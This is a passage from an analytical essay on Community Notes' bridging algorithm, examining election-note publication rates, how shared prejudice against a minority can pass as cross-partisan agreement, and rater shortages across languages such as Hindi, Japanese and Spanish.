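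*What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) combines surveys of 2.13 million people in 155 countries and places them on five scales: social liberalism, economic left-right, commitment to democracy, anti-elite sentiment, and support for religious authority in government. For 121 countries, it also compares the public with the parties, which experts had scored on similar scales. In 45 percent of these countries, the public and the parties were most sharply divided on the same scale, compared with the 22 percent expected by chance.

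Parties are therefore a better guide to a country's sharpest division than guessing, but they indicate the wrong one more than half the time. They indicated the right one in only 3 of the 23 countries where the public divided most over economics. The 45 percent figure is uncertain, because which division appears sharpest depends partly on the survey's questions. When two survey programmes covered the same country, they agreed on its sharpest division in only 41 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent expected by chance.

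The same surveys help to explain why one axis worked so well in the American pilot. In the United States, the correlation between people's positions on social and economic questions is 0.54, the highest of the 96 countries that Ibrahim and colleagues tested. In the median country it is 0.01. Because an American's position on abortion allows a fair guess about their position on taxes, a single axis loses little information about Americans' views, but it would lose more in most other countries.

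Surveys of attitudes can also miss important divides. In Iraq and Lebanon, whether people are Sunni or Shia strongly predicts which party they feel closest to. Cramér's V, the measure of association that Selway uses, is 0.67 in Iraq and 0.97 in Lebanon, where 1 would be perfect. Yet the same divide explains less than 1 percent of the variation in commitment to democracy. A study of whom people follow would probably find the sectarian divide more readily than a study of their opinions. Ideally, researchers would identify the cleavage an axis represents by asking raters about their religion, caste or language as well as their party and views.

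### Election notes and the cost of a political axis

When the axis captures party conflict, notes about that conflict are hard to publish, because a note that divides the parties' supporters tends to get a low intercept even if it is accurate.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested this on four national elections. They used keywords, such as party and candidate names, to find notes about each election, and compared how often these and other notes reached Helpful status.

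| Election | Election notes with Helpful status | Other notes with Helpful status |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Election notes did worse in all four countries. In the United States they succeeded less than half as often as other notes, and in the three European countries about a quarter less often. The comparison uses the text of the notes, so the loss of deleted posts doesn't affect it. To make sure a few words weren't driving the result, the researchers repeated the comparison 250 times with a random half of the keywords.

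They didn't check which notes were accurate, so some of the gap could be due to poorer notes. People may write more opinion and less correction during a campaign. *Request a Note* (2025) found that notes on political posts tended to be more polarised and less helpful, but notes on more clearly misleading posts tended to be less polarised and more helpful. Raters therefore seem to respond to whether a post is wrong, even though politics divides them.

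Andreou and Sirivianos found a similar gap in newer data. X published 7.4 percent of notes about elections, compared with 10.85 percent of all notes. It published even smaller shares of notes about immigration (6.7 percent) and about Israel and Gaza (6.3 percent), but 27.2 percent of notes about scams and fraud. Their keywords were mostly English, so these figures are less informative about elections discussed in other languages.

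The effect applies to the leaders of both sides. In Brazil, among posts with proposed notes, only 0.8 percent of President Lula's and 0.9 percent of his rival Jair Bolsonaro's had a note with Helpful status. The figure for one betting account was 88.9 percent. Deletions may make the politicians' figures look too low, but one would expect Lula and Bolsonaro to have similar figures in a system that requires agreement between their supporters.

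The requirement also has a benefit. *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis of more than a year of data by the think tank ISD, reports that people across the political spectrum appear to trust Community Notes, and links this trust to the system's collaborative and transparent design. It also concludes that the same design limits what the system can do about polarising content. X could publish more election notes by lowering the threshold, but more of them would then be accepted by only one side.

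People can disagree strongly even when the facts are easy to check. Renée DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a false claim that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles in 2026, had received none of the 24,000 votes in one batch of ballots. The claim spread widely and fed a belief that the election was rigged. Contributors wrote fifty notes to correct it, but X displayed none of them.

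## How hostility to a minority can pass as agreement across the divide

The fifty Los Angeles notes stayed hidden even though the facts were easy to check. Other notes can reach Helpful status because people at both ends of the axis share a prejudice. If supporters of both main parties dislike the same third group, they may both approve of a note that disparages it. The algorithm scores that agreement the same way it scores agreement on a note about a phone scam.

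A bridging algorithm can count hostility to a minority as agreement across the divide when the axis it has learned is not the division along which the minority is harmed. The large groups at the two ends of that axis may disagree about almost everything else but share a hostility to the minority.

### Where the minority stands on the axis

Sometimes the divide is over the minority itself, with a hostile dominant bloc on one side and the minority and its allies on the other. A note hostile to the minority then wins approval from only one side and fails like any other partisan note. Some bridging systems measure agreement within each group directly. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which concerns Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes bridging in terms of the share of each group that agrees with a statement. If the groups are Israelis and Palestinians,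 a statement that most Palestinians reject scores low for that group, however many Israelis agree with it.

Even then, an accurate note defending the minority also fails, because the hostile bloc rejects it. Ayalew and O'Sullivan (2025), in a comment to the Oversight Board, object that the phrase "divided audiences" understates how polarised many countries are on issues such as race. Such polarisation would stop a bridging system from publishing much about race, but it would at least keep out notes that only one side likes.

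In other countries, the dominant blocs divide over something other than the minority, such as taxes or a party leader, and both contain people hostile to the minority. The algorithm places members of the minority on the axis according to their ratings on these other subjects, so they may end up beside people who want them gone.

The minority may also have no members among the raters, so no ratings record its objections. The pilot could have contributed to this by filtering out raters who often disagreed with the provisional verdicts. A minority contributor who rated mainly notes about the minority, and disagreed with the provisional verdict on more than a third of them, would have lost their influence.

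### Three notes and three groups

In a hypothetical country, 45 percent of raters belong to bloc A, 45 percent to bloc B and 10 percent to a minority. Members of the minority usually rate notes as bloc B does, so the algorithm places them at B's end of the axis. Without regularisation, a note's score can be read as its predicted rating at the midpoint of the axis. That rating is halfway between the average rating at A's end and the average at B's end.

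Everyone in blocs A and B approves of a note hostile to the minority, and everyone in the minority rejects it. The average rating is 1 at A's end. At B's end it is 45 divided by 55, or 0.82, because that end combines bloc B's 45 approvals with the minority's 10 rejections. The midpoint of the two averages is 0.91.

The table compares this note with a partisan note that only bloc A likes and an accurate note that defends the minority against a false claim.

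| Note | Bloc A's rating | Bloc B's rating | Minority's rating | Average of all ratings | Score at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Hostile to the minority | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Accurate, defends the minority | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

These scores include the baseline for how readily people approve of notes. If the baseline is 0.2, the pilot's threshold of 0.40 for the note intercept corresponds to a score of 0.60, so the hostile note passes easily and the other two fail. Adding the pilot's penalties, with raters at +0.8 and −0.8, gives note intercepts of 0.26 for the partisan note, 0.62 for the hostile one and 0.21 for the accurate one, so still only the hostile note passes.

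The minority is harmed in two ways. X attaches notes to posts, so the hostile note could appear as a correction under a truthful post by a member of the minority. Meanwhile, the false claim that the accurate note was meant to correct stays up without a note, and readers who see notes on other posts may find it more believable as a result. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research by Pennycook and colleagues (2020) showing that when some false headlines carry warnings, people find the false headlines without warnings more believable.

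A plain majority vote would also have published the hostile note, with 90 percent approval. Bridging isn't the source of the hostility, but in this example it barely changes the result and doesn't give people the protection from a majority that they expect from it.

The hostile note can reach the 0.60 threshold without approval from most of bloc B. If all of bloc A approves of it, it needs approval from only about a quarter of bloc B, or about 40 percent with the pilot's penalties. Even if everyone in bloc B approved of the accurate note, bloc A's low ratings would hold it to 0.60.

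### How much the minority's own ratings count

If no members of the minority rated notes, the hostile note would score 1.00 instead of 0.91, and the accurate one 0.40 instead of 0.44. So recruiting members of the minority as contributors helps only a little while the axis stays the same. If they were all at B's end of the axis, they would have to outnumber bloc B by more than four to one to bring the hostile note below 0.60. If they were split evenly between the two ends, the note would still score 0.90.

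Changing the axis makes a much bigger difference. If the minority were at one end and everyone else at the other, the same ratings would give the hostile note 0.50 and the accurate one 0.70, reversing the verdicts. These figures assume that the algorithm's zero point is halfway between the two ends, which is reasonable when the ends are similar in size. But the penalty on rater factors tends to move the zero point towards the larger group, so a minority of 10 percent might get much less protection than these figures suggest, even if the axis separated it from everyone else.

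Objections that lie off the axis still have some effect on a note's score. When the objectors are spread evenly between the two ends, the score is the share of raters who approve of the note, so a group of more than 40 percent could block it even though the axis didn't represent the group's disagreement.

X's data are consistent with this. Among notes with at least 50 ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 9.5 percent of those that united left and right but split raters along the second axis, compared with 18.3 percent overall. X published only 0.45 percent of notes that split left and right but united raters along the second axis. Opposition off the main axis therefore reduces a note's chances, but far less than opposition along it. And the second axis reflects a disagreement widespread enough to improve predictions across the whole platform, whereas a small minority has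 too few raters to have that effect.

X's stricter standard for notes with unexpectedly many "Incorrect" ratings might help. In the example, the model predicts that everyone at B's end will like the hostile note, so "Incorrect" ratings from members of the minority would count as unexpected. But enough of them would have to rate the note, and "Incorrect" is a poor label for a note that contains only true statements chosen to make the minority look dangerous.

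### Why a high score looks like evidence of fairness

By the system's measure, the hostile note is the least partisan of the three. With raters at +0.8 and −0.8, its factor would be about 0.11, compared with 0.63 for the partisan note and −0.30 for the accurate one. X also requires a note's factor to be between −0.5 and 0.5, according to Andreou and Sirivianos. The hostile note would meet that requirement, but the partisan note would not.

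A survey like the one Wojcik and colleagues used to test the original algorithm could lead researchers to the same mistake. In the invented country, a survey that recorded only people's political side would show that 100 percent of A's side and 82 percent of B's side liked the hostile note. Most researchers would correctly call that strong cross-party appeal. Unless they also asked whether people belonged to the minority, they would not discover that the 18 percent of B's side who disliked the note all did.

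The algorithm removes only the partisanship that its axis represents, but companies and researchers describe the score in ways that encourage people to read more into it. According to the Oversight Board's summary of Meta's request, the company has said that its approach helps notes reflect a range of perspectives and "reduces the risk of bias". *Community by Design* (2025) describes Community Notes as judging quality in an "objective" sense (quotation marks in the original) by removing the effect of partisanship.

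Contributors use the same reasoning to answer accusations of bias. Birdwatch Archive (2023), a website that displays X's public data on notes, has an English note from October 2023 in which a contributor argued that X wouldn't display an inaccurate note backed mainly by "white supremacist" raters, because people with opposing viewpoints wouldn't rate it highly enough. In a Japanese note from about two weeks later, also in the archive, a contributor denied that Community Notes had anything to do with Japan's online far right, on the grounds that users with varied viewpoints have to find a note helpful before X displays it.

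Both arguments work if the prejudice is confined to one end of the axis. If it exists at both ends, requiring agreement offers little protection. It also makes complaints easier to dismiss, because when a member of the minority calls a published note biased, people can answer that users who normally disagree found it helpful.

### The Oversight Board's argument and the experts' reply

The concern predates plans to use bridging abroad, and it also applies in the United States. Ovadya and Thorburn wrote in 2023 that some people on the political left and right probably share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, and that bridging may be "too neutral" a goal without further constraints. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022), a study of how people want platforms to handle misleading content, had already called for research on protecting minorities from decisions made by consensus.

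The Oversight Board applied the argument to Meta's expansion plans in an opinion published in March 2026. It found that shared prejudice against a minority could serve as the "bridge" between majority groups that otherwise disagree, and considered this more likely when few members of the minority are contributors. Its gravest warning was that, in an armed conflict, the algorithm might bridge two dominant groups that are both hostile to a third and publish notes that incite violence against that third group.

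The Board's only concrete example comes from a group of South Asian organisations that described majoritarian notes on X in India. The Board says it is hard to know how far this limited example generalises, but considers the risk plausible enough that Meta should assess it country by country.

This argument seems about right. It assumes nothing unusual about how the algorithm works, only that people on both sides of the divide share a prejudice, that the minority is too small to affect the score much, and that someone writes the note. It is much less clear how often these conditions occur together. Rating a note helpful is also different from sharing its attitude. Meta requires notes to include a supporting link, and raters can cite whether a note uses neutral language as a reason for their rating. Crude abuse may fail on those grounds even among people who agree with it. A note that is one-sided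 but calm and well-sourced is more likely to pass.

Hattotuwa (2025), in *Submission to Meta Oversight Board*, argues instead that the algorithm fails in societies with "cross-partisan agreement on targeting minorities" because it can't identify any disagreement. This could be true where people agree about nearly everything, or where a government has silenced the opposition. But the blocs in the example disagree constantly about other subjects, so the algorithm would have plenty of disagreement to learn from, and it would work normally and publish the hostile note. A company that tested only whether a country had enough disagreement for bridging would miss this problem.

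Some of the experts the Board consulted replied that the algorithm was meant to find limited areas of agreement between people with different perspectives, not to capture every dimension of political disagreement. Notes that reflect such agreement can still be useful in a country with several overlapping divisions. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the people who built the algorithm describes a similar aim, recalling that they wanted notes on polarising subjects such as COVID to be found helpful "even by people who normally disagree".

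This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that bridging leaves too much out. ISD found that about half of the notes on roughly 27,000 posts concerned soft news, such as culture and lifestyle, while accurate and well-sourced notes about politically charged events often went unpublished. A system that handles fake celebrity stories but not contested politics is still worth having, provided that something else handles the politics. On this view, X's failure to publish the accurate note defending the minority is a known drawback of a cautious design.

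The reply does much less to answer the worry about the hostile note. When two parties agree that an advertisement is a scam, they leave out only the scammers, but when they agree that a minority is dangerous, they leave out the people with the most to lose. To avoid this, the algorithm has to register the division between the people a note is about and the people who approve of it, though it doesn't have to represent every division in the country.

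The reply also fits poorly with how Meta describes its system. If a high score means only that two particular groups agree, Meta shouldn't present it as a sign that a note reflects a range of perspectives.

### Evidence from outside India

Outside India, there is no well-documented case of X publishing a false or abusive note about a minority because both dominant blocs approved of it. To document one, researchers would have to show that the note reached Helpful status, that people at both ends of the axis supported it, and that it misrepresented the minority. They could establish the first two by refitting the model on X's public data. For the third, they would have to judge the note's accuracy, which can be hard when its facts are true but selective. X's data also doesn't record raters' ethnicity or religion, so researchers would need another way to find out what members of the minority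 thought of the note.

The most suggestive material comes from Japan. *在日クルド人に関する偽情報への対策とカウンターナラティブの設計* (Matsuda 松田, 2025), a briefing on disinformation about Kurds in Japan, reports that X users posted about Kurds some 45,000 times in the ten or so years before a July 2023 incident involving Kurds in the city of Kawaguchi, and more than 4.8 million times in the year and a half after it. The falsehoods included footage said to show riots that never happened and claims that Kurdish cultural events had no permit.

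Matsuda suggests that people without firm political convictions may help to spread these claims out of anxiety about their own lives or public order. If so, hostility to Kurds may well cross Japan's party lines, as it would have to for a bridging algorithm to treat shared prejudice as agreement. But the briefing doesn't examine Community Notes or test whether supporters of different parties share the hostility.

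Contributors have written notes on both sides of the issue. In November 2023, one note in the Birdwatch Archive warned that songs at a festival, apparently a Kurdish one, had lyrics about killing Turks. It linked to the Turkish embassy and Japan's immigration agency so that readers could complain. In the archived record, the note still needed more ratings, so X hadn't displayed it. In April 2024, another contributor wrote that Kurds have a country to return to and that, according to an ambassador, they are not persecuted there.

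Other contributors wrote notes defending Kurds. One note challenged a post that called the persecution of Kurds in Turkey a lie, citing arrests of members of a pro-Kurdish party and the threat to ban the party. Another explained that a photo said to show Kurds in Kawaguchi was taken in an entertainment district of Tokyo, and that there was no evidence the people in it were Kurds. It is unclear whether X displayed any of these three notes.

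A dispute about Korean schools in Japan shows how hard it can be to tell which note is hostile. The government had excluded the schools from a programme that waives high school fees, and a post called this discrimination. In December 2023, a contributor wrote a note calling the post misleading and citing the schools' alleged links to North Korea and a court ruling that the government had acted within its discretion. A second contributor objected that the post was an opinion about the government's conduct and didn't mislead anyone. That objection was first rated not helpful, and its status later changed to needing more ratings.

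The first of these notes may be accurate about the ruling, but a lawful policy can still be discriminatory. If contributors from both of Japan's main political camps had approved of the note, many Koreans in Japan would have seen it as official-looking support for their exclusion, while many other people would have seen it as useful context. A researcher counting hostile notes would have to decide which view was right.

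There is better evidence that accurate notes fail to appear. In the summer of 2024, rioters in Britain attacked mosques and hotels housing asylum seekers after false claims that the man who had killed three girls in Southport was a Muslim asylum seeker. The Oversight Board cites an analysis of five high-profile accounts that spread false information during the riots. Their posts had more than 430 million views, and only one of the 1,060 posts they shared at the height of the violence received a note.

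This was a serious failure to protect a minority, but axis mismatch may not have been the cause. Some of the 1,060 posts may not have needed a note. Contributors may also have been too slow, since ISD found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. Or British raters may have split along party lines over immigration, in which case the axis did match the conflict and bridging blocked the corrections because the two sides disagreed about them.

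The evidence about Arab citizens of Israel is only indirect. Among the thirteen countries in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study, the axis the algorithm learned matched the main party divide least well in Israel. The ratings may therefore reflect some other division, but the study didn't test whether that division is between Jews and Arabs.

Sri Lanka has the kind of conflict that could produce this problem. The *Sri Lanka HRIA Executive Summary*, a human rights assessment written in late 2018, reports that Tamils complained of widespread discrimination in education, government jobs and housing. It also describes growing tension between the Sinhalese majority and Muslims, some of which played out on Facebook. Hattotuwa warns that languages such as Sinhala will have too few contributors, but he doesn't describe any notes about Tamils or Muslims. Facebook had no such notes when he wrote, because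 Meta's community notes still covered only American content.

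## Who rates: language, numbers and missing groups

Sinhala is one of many languages that may have too few contributors for Community Notes to work. A shortage of raters delays notes, and it also affects which divisions the algorithm can measure. The algorithm learns its axis from ratings, so a division between two groups can appear on that axis only if people from both groups rate many notes.

### Who gets into the model

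Contributors are self-selected. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* that people can join after six months of activity on X if they have confirmed a phone number and followed the platform's rules. The algorithm then excludes anyone with fewer than 10 ratings and any note with fewer than 5. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, 28.6 percent of the 1.15 million raters and 16.9 percent of notes fell below these thresholds. Meta also requires 10 ratings before a contributor's ratings count, according to its *Community Notes* page.

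Low participation by one group can reduce how much of the variation in ratings a division explains. Suppose a group makes up 25 percent of a country but only 2 percent of its raters. The p(1 − p) part of the earlier formula, where p is the group's share of raters, is then 0.02 instead of 0.19, so the division explains about a tenth of the variation it would explain if all groups participated at the same rate.

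*FORUM ASIAs submission to Meta* (2025) raises the question of whether socially marginalised groups could be left out of contributor pools. Outsiders can't answer it from X's public data, which contain nothing about contributors' religion, caste or ethnicity. A 2023 note in the Birdwatch Archive quotes X's guide as saying that the programme doesn't ask about demographics such as location, gender or political affiliation. *A Deep Dive into X's Community Notes*, the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas' study of English and Spanish notes, lists this lack of data as a limit on what anyone can learn about contributors' diversity.

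Some of the secrecy is justified. FORUM-ASIA also asks whether contributors could face state surveillance, reprisals or having their private details published, and members of a persecuted minority have more reason than most to worry. X keeps contributors' notes separate from their public profiles, which should make it safer to take part but also makes it harder for researchers to find out who is missing.

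### Where the notes come from

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that 48.2 percent of notes relate to the United States, 10.1 percent to Japan, 6.6 to the United Kingdom, 6.2 to Spain, 5.6 to France and 5.1 to Brazil. (The text of their paper omits Spain from the leading countries, but their map puts it fourth.) Germany has 3.0 percent, India 2.6, Kenya 0.2 and Indonesia 0.1.

X doesn't publish a country for each note, so the researchers inferred it. They first assigned notes that were written in a national language and cited a national website, which left 71.2 percent of notes unassigned. They then assigned each rater to the country whose notes that person rated most, and used the raters' countries to assign the remaining notes. The small shares are therefore approximate. But within the European Union, the estimated number of contributors per country correlates strongly with the number of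 active X users (0.82, where 1 would be perfect), so the method seems to work reasonably well there.

That correlation also suggests that some countries have few notes simply because they have few X users. India needs another explanation.

### South Asian languages

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *X’s Community Notes and the South Asian Misinformation Crisis* reports that only 1,737 of 1.85 million notes, or 0.094 percent, were in South Asian languages. The region has about a quarter of the world's population and 4.9 percent of X's monthly users. The share of notes in its languages would have to be about fifty times as large to match its share of users.

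Most weeks had fewer than ten notes in each language. The number rose ten- to twentyfold for two or three weeks around elections, then fell back. The Center blames part of the shortage on an interface, guidelines and sign-up process that still rely heavily on English.

*Community Notes as One Layer in a Multi-Stack Moderation System*, the Trusted Information Alliance's comment to the Oversight Board, reports a similar result from a later count. By early December 2025, 2,241 of the more than 2.5 million notes on X were in ten languages used in India. That share is correctly listed as 0.0894 percent in the comment's table but is given in the text as 0.894 percent.

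| Language | People who wrote notes | Notes written | Notes with Helpful status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 389 | 1,264 | 40 |
| Urdu | 204 | 544 | 9 |
| Tamil | 100 | 224 | 4 |
| Marathi | 45 | 70 | 0 |
| Malayalam | 26 | 83 | 0 |
| Telugu | 18 | 21 | 1 |
| Kannada | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| Bengali | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Gujarati | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Punjabi | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The second column counts people who write notes, and many more people rate them. Worldwide, X had about three and a half contributors for every writer at the end of 2025. At that ratio, Hindi would have had about 1,400 raters and Bengali about 28. The true numbers could be higher, since someone who writes notes only in English may still rate Hindi ones. Some of the Urdu, Tamil and Bengali writers presumably live outside India.

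The table also points to a problem with how people qualify to write notes. A new contributor must first earn a rating score of 5 by giving ratings that match the verdicts notes eventually receive. But no note in Marathi, Malayalam, Kannada, Bengali or Punjabi had a verdict of either kind when the Alliance collected its data, so someone who read only Bengali could have rated every Bengali note on X without qualifying to write one. The eight people who wrote in Bengali almost certainly earned their scores on notes in other languages, most likely English.

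### Conflicting figures on the same study

*How X's Community Notes Leave South Asians Disproportionately Exposed to Misinformation* (Bassett, 2025), an article by the Center's research director about its study, gives different numbers. It counts 1,608 notes in South Asian languages, of which only 37 ever appeared publicly. It still gives their share of all notes as 0.094 percent, which fits 1,737 notes but not 1,608 (that would be 0.087 percent). The smaller number may be an earlier count or a subset. Such notes are extremely rare by either count.

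The publication rate is harder to reconcile. Bassett's figures give 2.3 percent, but according to the Center's report, just under 40 percent of South Asian drafts meet the "helpful + bridging" requirement, compared with about 65 percent of English drafts. The Center's percentages can't be shares of all notes written, because X publishes only about 8 percent of English notes.

Bassett presents the figures as the shares of notes that pass a second test, for bridging, after passing a first test, for helpfulness. This reading doesn't work well either. If 65 percent of the English notes that passed the first test were published, only about 12 percent of English notes could have passed that test. Yet nearly 60 percent of all ratings worldwide are "Helpful".

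The confusion probably comes from the 0.40 threshold, which applies to the note intercept. The Center's report describes it as a rule that at least 40 percent of raters must find a note helpful. A note's intercept can differ widely from its approval rate. In the earlier example, all ten like-minded raters approve of a note, but its intercept is only 0.18. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, recalculated the scores with X's own code and found no note below 0.4 with Helpful status.

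The best estimate is therefore 37 out of 1,608, or 2.3 percent. The Alliance's count of 55 out of 2,241, or 2.5 percent, supports it.

### Indians who write in English

Counting notes by language makes Indian participation look much smaller than it is. The 2.6 percent share that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report would be between 30,000 and 50,000 notes, depending on which of their data sets it refers to. Even if every South Asian-language note in the Center's study came from India, more than nine in ten Indian notes would be in another language, mainly English. The accounts that attracted the most notes in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's Indian data include the Congress party, its politician Rahul Gandhi and the news agency ANI, so these notes seem to be about Indian affairs.

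India has enough notes to fit an axis, but the axis comes mostly from contributors comfortable reading and arguing in English. The Alliance points out that new internet users from smaller cities and rural areas use Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and other local languages. If the English-reading contributors differ from these users in caste, region or religion, the axis will reflect divisions among the English readers. Nobody can check how much the two groups differ without demographic data.

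English notes also do little for people who can't read them. The people who see a false rumour in Marathi may be unable to read an English correction, even one that raters from every Indian party approved.

### Publication rates across languages

Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo's *Community Notes* (2025) has the most useful comparison across languages. They classified 671,358 notes written between September 2024 and June 2025, after X had opened the programme worldwide. The table shows ten of the fifteen languages with more than 1,000 notes. Notes per writer are calculated from the paper's totals.

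| Language | Writers | Notes | Notes per writer | Share with Helpful status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 104,852 | 413,950 | 3.9 | 7.81% |
| Spanish | 18,802 | 62,753 | 3.3 | 9.15% |
| Japanese | 11,494 | 58,776 | 5.1 | 11.55% |
| Portuguese | 9,382 | 42,140 | 4.5 | 12.95% |
| German | 4,440 | 14,891 | 3.4 | 7.14% |
| Turkish | 3,819 | 14,621 | 3.8 | 16.50% |
| Hebrew | 1,361 | 5,816 | 4.3 | 12.00% |
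| Polish | 1,357 | 5,523 | 4.1 | 5.83% |
| Serbian | 494 | 1,818 | 3.7 | 24.26% |
| Indonesian | 429 | 1,148 | 2.7 | 12.80% |

A small language community doesn't necessarily get a small share of its notes published. Serbian has fewer than 500 writers but the highest publication rate, while English has by far the most raters and one of the lower rates. X uses separate models for newer regions and non-English communities, partly to make publication easier, and these may have helped.

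A high publication rate can also be a bad sign. It may mean that Serbian raters agree about a lot, or that the notes concern uncontroversial subjects. But if the axis misses the main local division, notes will also pass easily, including ones that only one side would accept. The rate alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Languages with very few notes do worse. Of the 48 with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no note with Helpful status. Stewart and colleagues suggest that X's special models stop helping below about 100 notes. That may be true, but chance could also explain the result, because most of these languages had 10 notes or fewer and 15 had only one. At a success rate of 8 percent, a language with one note would have no Helpful note 92 percent of the time, even if it faced no disadvantage.

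A shortage of raters can still block notes directly. Suppose 80 percent of a language's raters are on one side of the axis. A note with only five ratings has a 33 percent chance of getting all of them from the same side. With 26 ratings, the median in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, the chance is about 0.3 percent. X's topic models need even more ratings because they require at least five raters on each side. If only one rater in ten is on the smaller side, a note needs about 50 ratings before a topic model is likely to affect the result.

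### German and Spanish

In a comment to the Oversight Board, the Jena Institute for Democracy and Civil Society reports that X published 2,228 of 35,508 German notes, or about 6 percent. Another 91 percent didn't get enough votes. Of the 7,353 people who wrote German notes, 3,175 wrote only one.

In Stewart and colleagues' figures, the rate for German is less than a percentage point below the rate for English, so six percent does not by itself show a failure to adapt the system to Germany. In a sample of German notes that the Institute examined, 55.5 percent were opinions, mischief or arguments about other notes rather than corrections to posts. Publishing every accurate correction would therefore still leave the rate well below 100 percent.

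The publication rate for Spanish notes has changed more. Braga (2025), in *DDIA Public Comment to the Meta Oversight Board on Community-Driven Content Moderation*, reports that X published 3.6 percent of Spanish notes in 2023 and 7.1 percent in early 2025, while the English rate fell from 9.5 to 4.9 percent. Braga concludes that Spanish still trails English overall, but by 2025 the Spanish rate was higher, as it is in Stewart and colleagues' data.

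Spanish notes did this despite getting less attention. Among notes written in 2024, 37 percent of Spanish ones never received a rating, compared with 8 percent of English ones. The main obstacle for Spanish notes may therefore be getting someone to look at them, and more raters would help with that. English notes mostly get ratings but then fail to win enough agreement.

Spanish is also shared by many countries. By Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's estimates, Spain has more notes than Argentina, Mexico, Colombia and Chile combined (6.2 percent against 3.7). If X fits one model to Spanish-speaking raters, disputes in Spain could influence the model's axis the most. Mexican or Colombian raters who also rate notes about Spain would then get positions that partly reflect Spain's politics.

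Low publication rates may not drive many note writers away. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, with data up to June 2026, compare writers whose first notes scored just above and just below 0.4, and find no clear effect of publication on whether they continue. An earlier version of their paper found that publication made first-time writers 5 percent more likely to continue, according to Mohammadi and colleagues. The current comparison combines all languages, so it might miss an effect in the smallest ones, where losing writers would shrink communities that are already small.

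### Why Japan does well

Japan has the second-largest share of notes, its writers produce the most notes each of any in the table, and its notes are more likely than English ones to be published. (Stewart and colleagues report more than six notes per Japanese writer in their text, but their totals give 5.1.) Indicator (2025) found that the average number of people writing notes in Japanese rose by 8 percent in 2025, while the worldwide number of monthly writers fell by 8.4 percent.

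Launch dates explain little of the difference in note counts between languages. X opened Community Notes in Japan in March 2023, but it opened the program in Brazil the same month. Germany and Italy both joined in June 2023, yet there are nearly five times as many notes in German as in Italian.

Good sources don't explain the Japanese rate either. Japanese notes that cite a recognised fact-checking organisation reach Helpful status 25 percent of the time, compared with about 11.6 percent for all Japanese notes. But only 1.7 percent of Japanese notes cite one, and without those notes the overall rate would fall only to about 11.3 percent.

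Japan might benefit from having a language that few people use elsewhere. Most ratings on Japanese notes come from people who know the local context, and few of these notes should fail the rule that 80 percent of ratings must come from the same group. The same is true of Polish, but Polish notes have the lowest publication rate in the table.

A more promising explanation is that party conflict affects fewer notes in Japan. Among the thirteen countries, the learned axis follows party politics closely in Poland and Germany, and Polish and German notes have low publication rates. The axis follows party politics least closely in Israel and Japan, and Hebrew and Japanese notes have higher publication rates. Brazil doesn't fit the pattern, because its axis follows party politics closely but Portuguese notes also have higher publication rates. With so few countries, the pattern could easily be chance.

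Even if the pattern is real, it could mean that Japanese raters are less divided or that the axis misses what divides them. The difference matters a great deal for Kurds and Koreans in Japan. Researchers could investigate by fitting a model to Japanese ratings alone and testing whether a second axis improves its predictions.

### What "helpful" means in another language

Raters answer a question, and its meaning may change when a company translates it. "Helpful" could become a word closer to "useful", "correct" or "kind", and someone might find a true but insulting note correct without finding it kind. If the words differ in meaning between two languages, the algorithm treats answers to different questions as the same measurement.

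The reasons that raters give have the same problem. On X, raters can choose reasons such as that a note is easy to understand or uses neutral language. Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) explains that people who rate a note as unhelpful choose from a list of reasons, and that these answers also inform the rating system. The sides in a dispute often disagree about which language is neutral, for example when each has its own name for a territory or a community.

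A small change in wording could affect whether a note is published. In the simplified model used earlier, with a baseline of 0.2 and equal numbers of raters at both ends of the axis, a note approved by 70 percent of each side has an intercept of 0.43 and passes. If a stricter-sounding word led one in ten of those supporters to choose "Not Helpful" instead, approval would fall to 63 percent and the intercept to 0.37, so the note would fail. A model fitted only to that language could absorb some of the change into its baseline, but in a model shared with other languages, more of the change would show up in the notes' intercepts.

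No one seems to have measured this effect directly. Publication rates can't isolate it, because they also depend on the notes, the raters and the model. A company could show bilingual contributors the same notes, ask the question in each language in random order, and compare their answers. This test would be cheap, and Meta could run it before launching in a new country.

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate suggests machine-translating notes in languages such as Hindi, Bengali and Nepali into English so that more contributors from the region could rate them. This could ease the shortage of raters, particularly since Mohammadi and colleagues found that only 16 percent of writers had written notes in more than one language. But raters would be judging the translation. One draft in the Center's report used the insult "haram-khor", translated there as "parasite/cheat". If the machine translation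 were milder, the note would seem more acceptable to raters than to the people it insults.

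## India: caste, religion and Community Notes since 2024

Two disputes in India come closer than the Japanese material to testing bridging on caste and religion. During the 2024 election, X displayed no notes on the ruling party's claims that its opponents would divert resources to Muslims. In early 2026, it displayed several notes attacking policies for disadvantaged castes, under posts by the same party's leaders. Journalists documented both disputes mainly from what they could see on X, not from ratings data, so it is clearer which notes X displayed than why it displayed or withheld them.

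### Party, religion and caste

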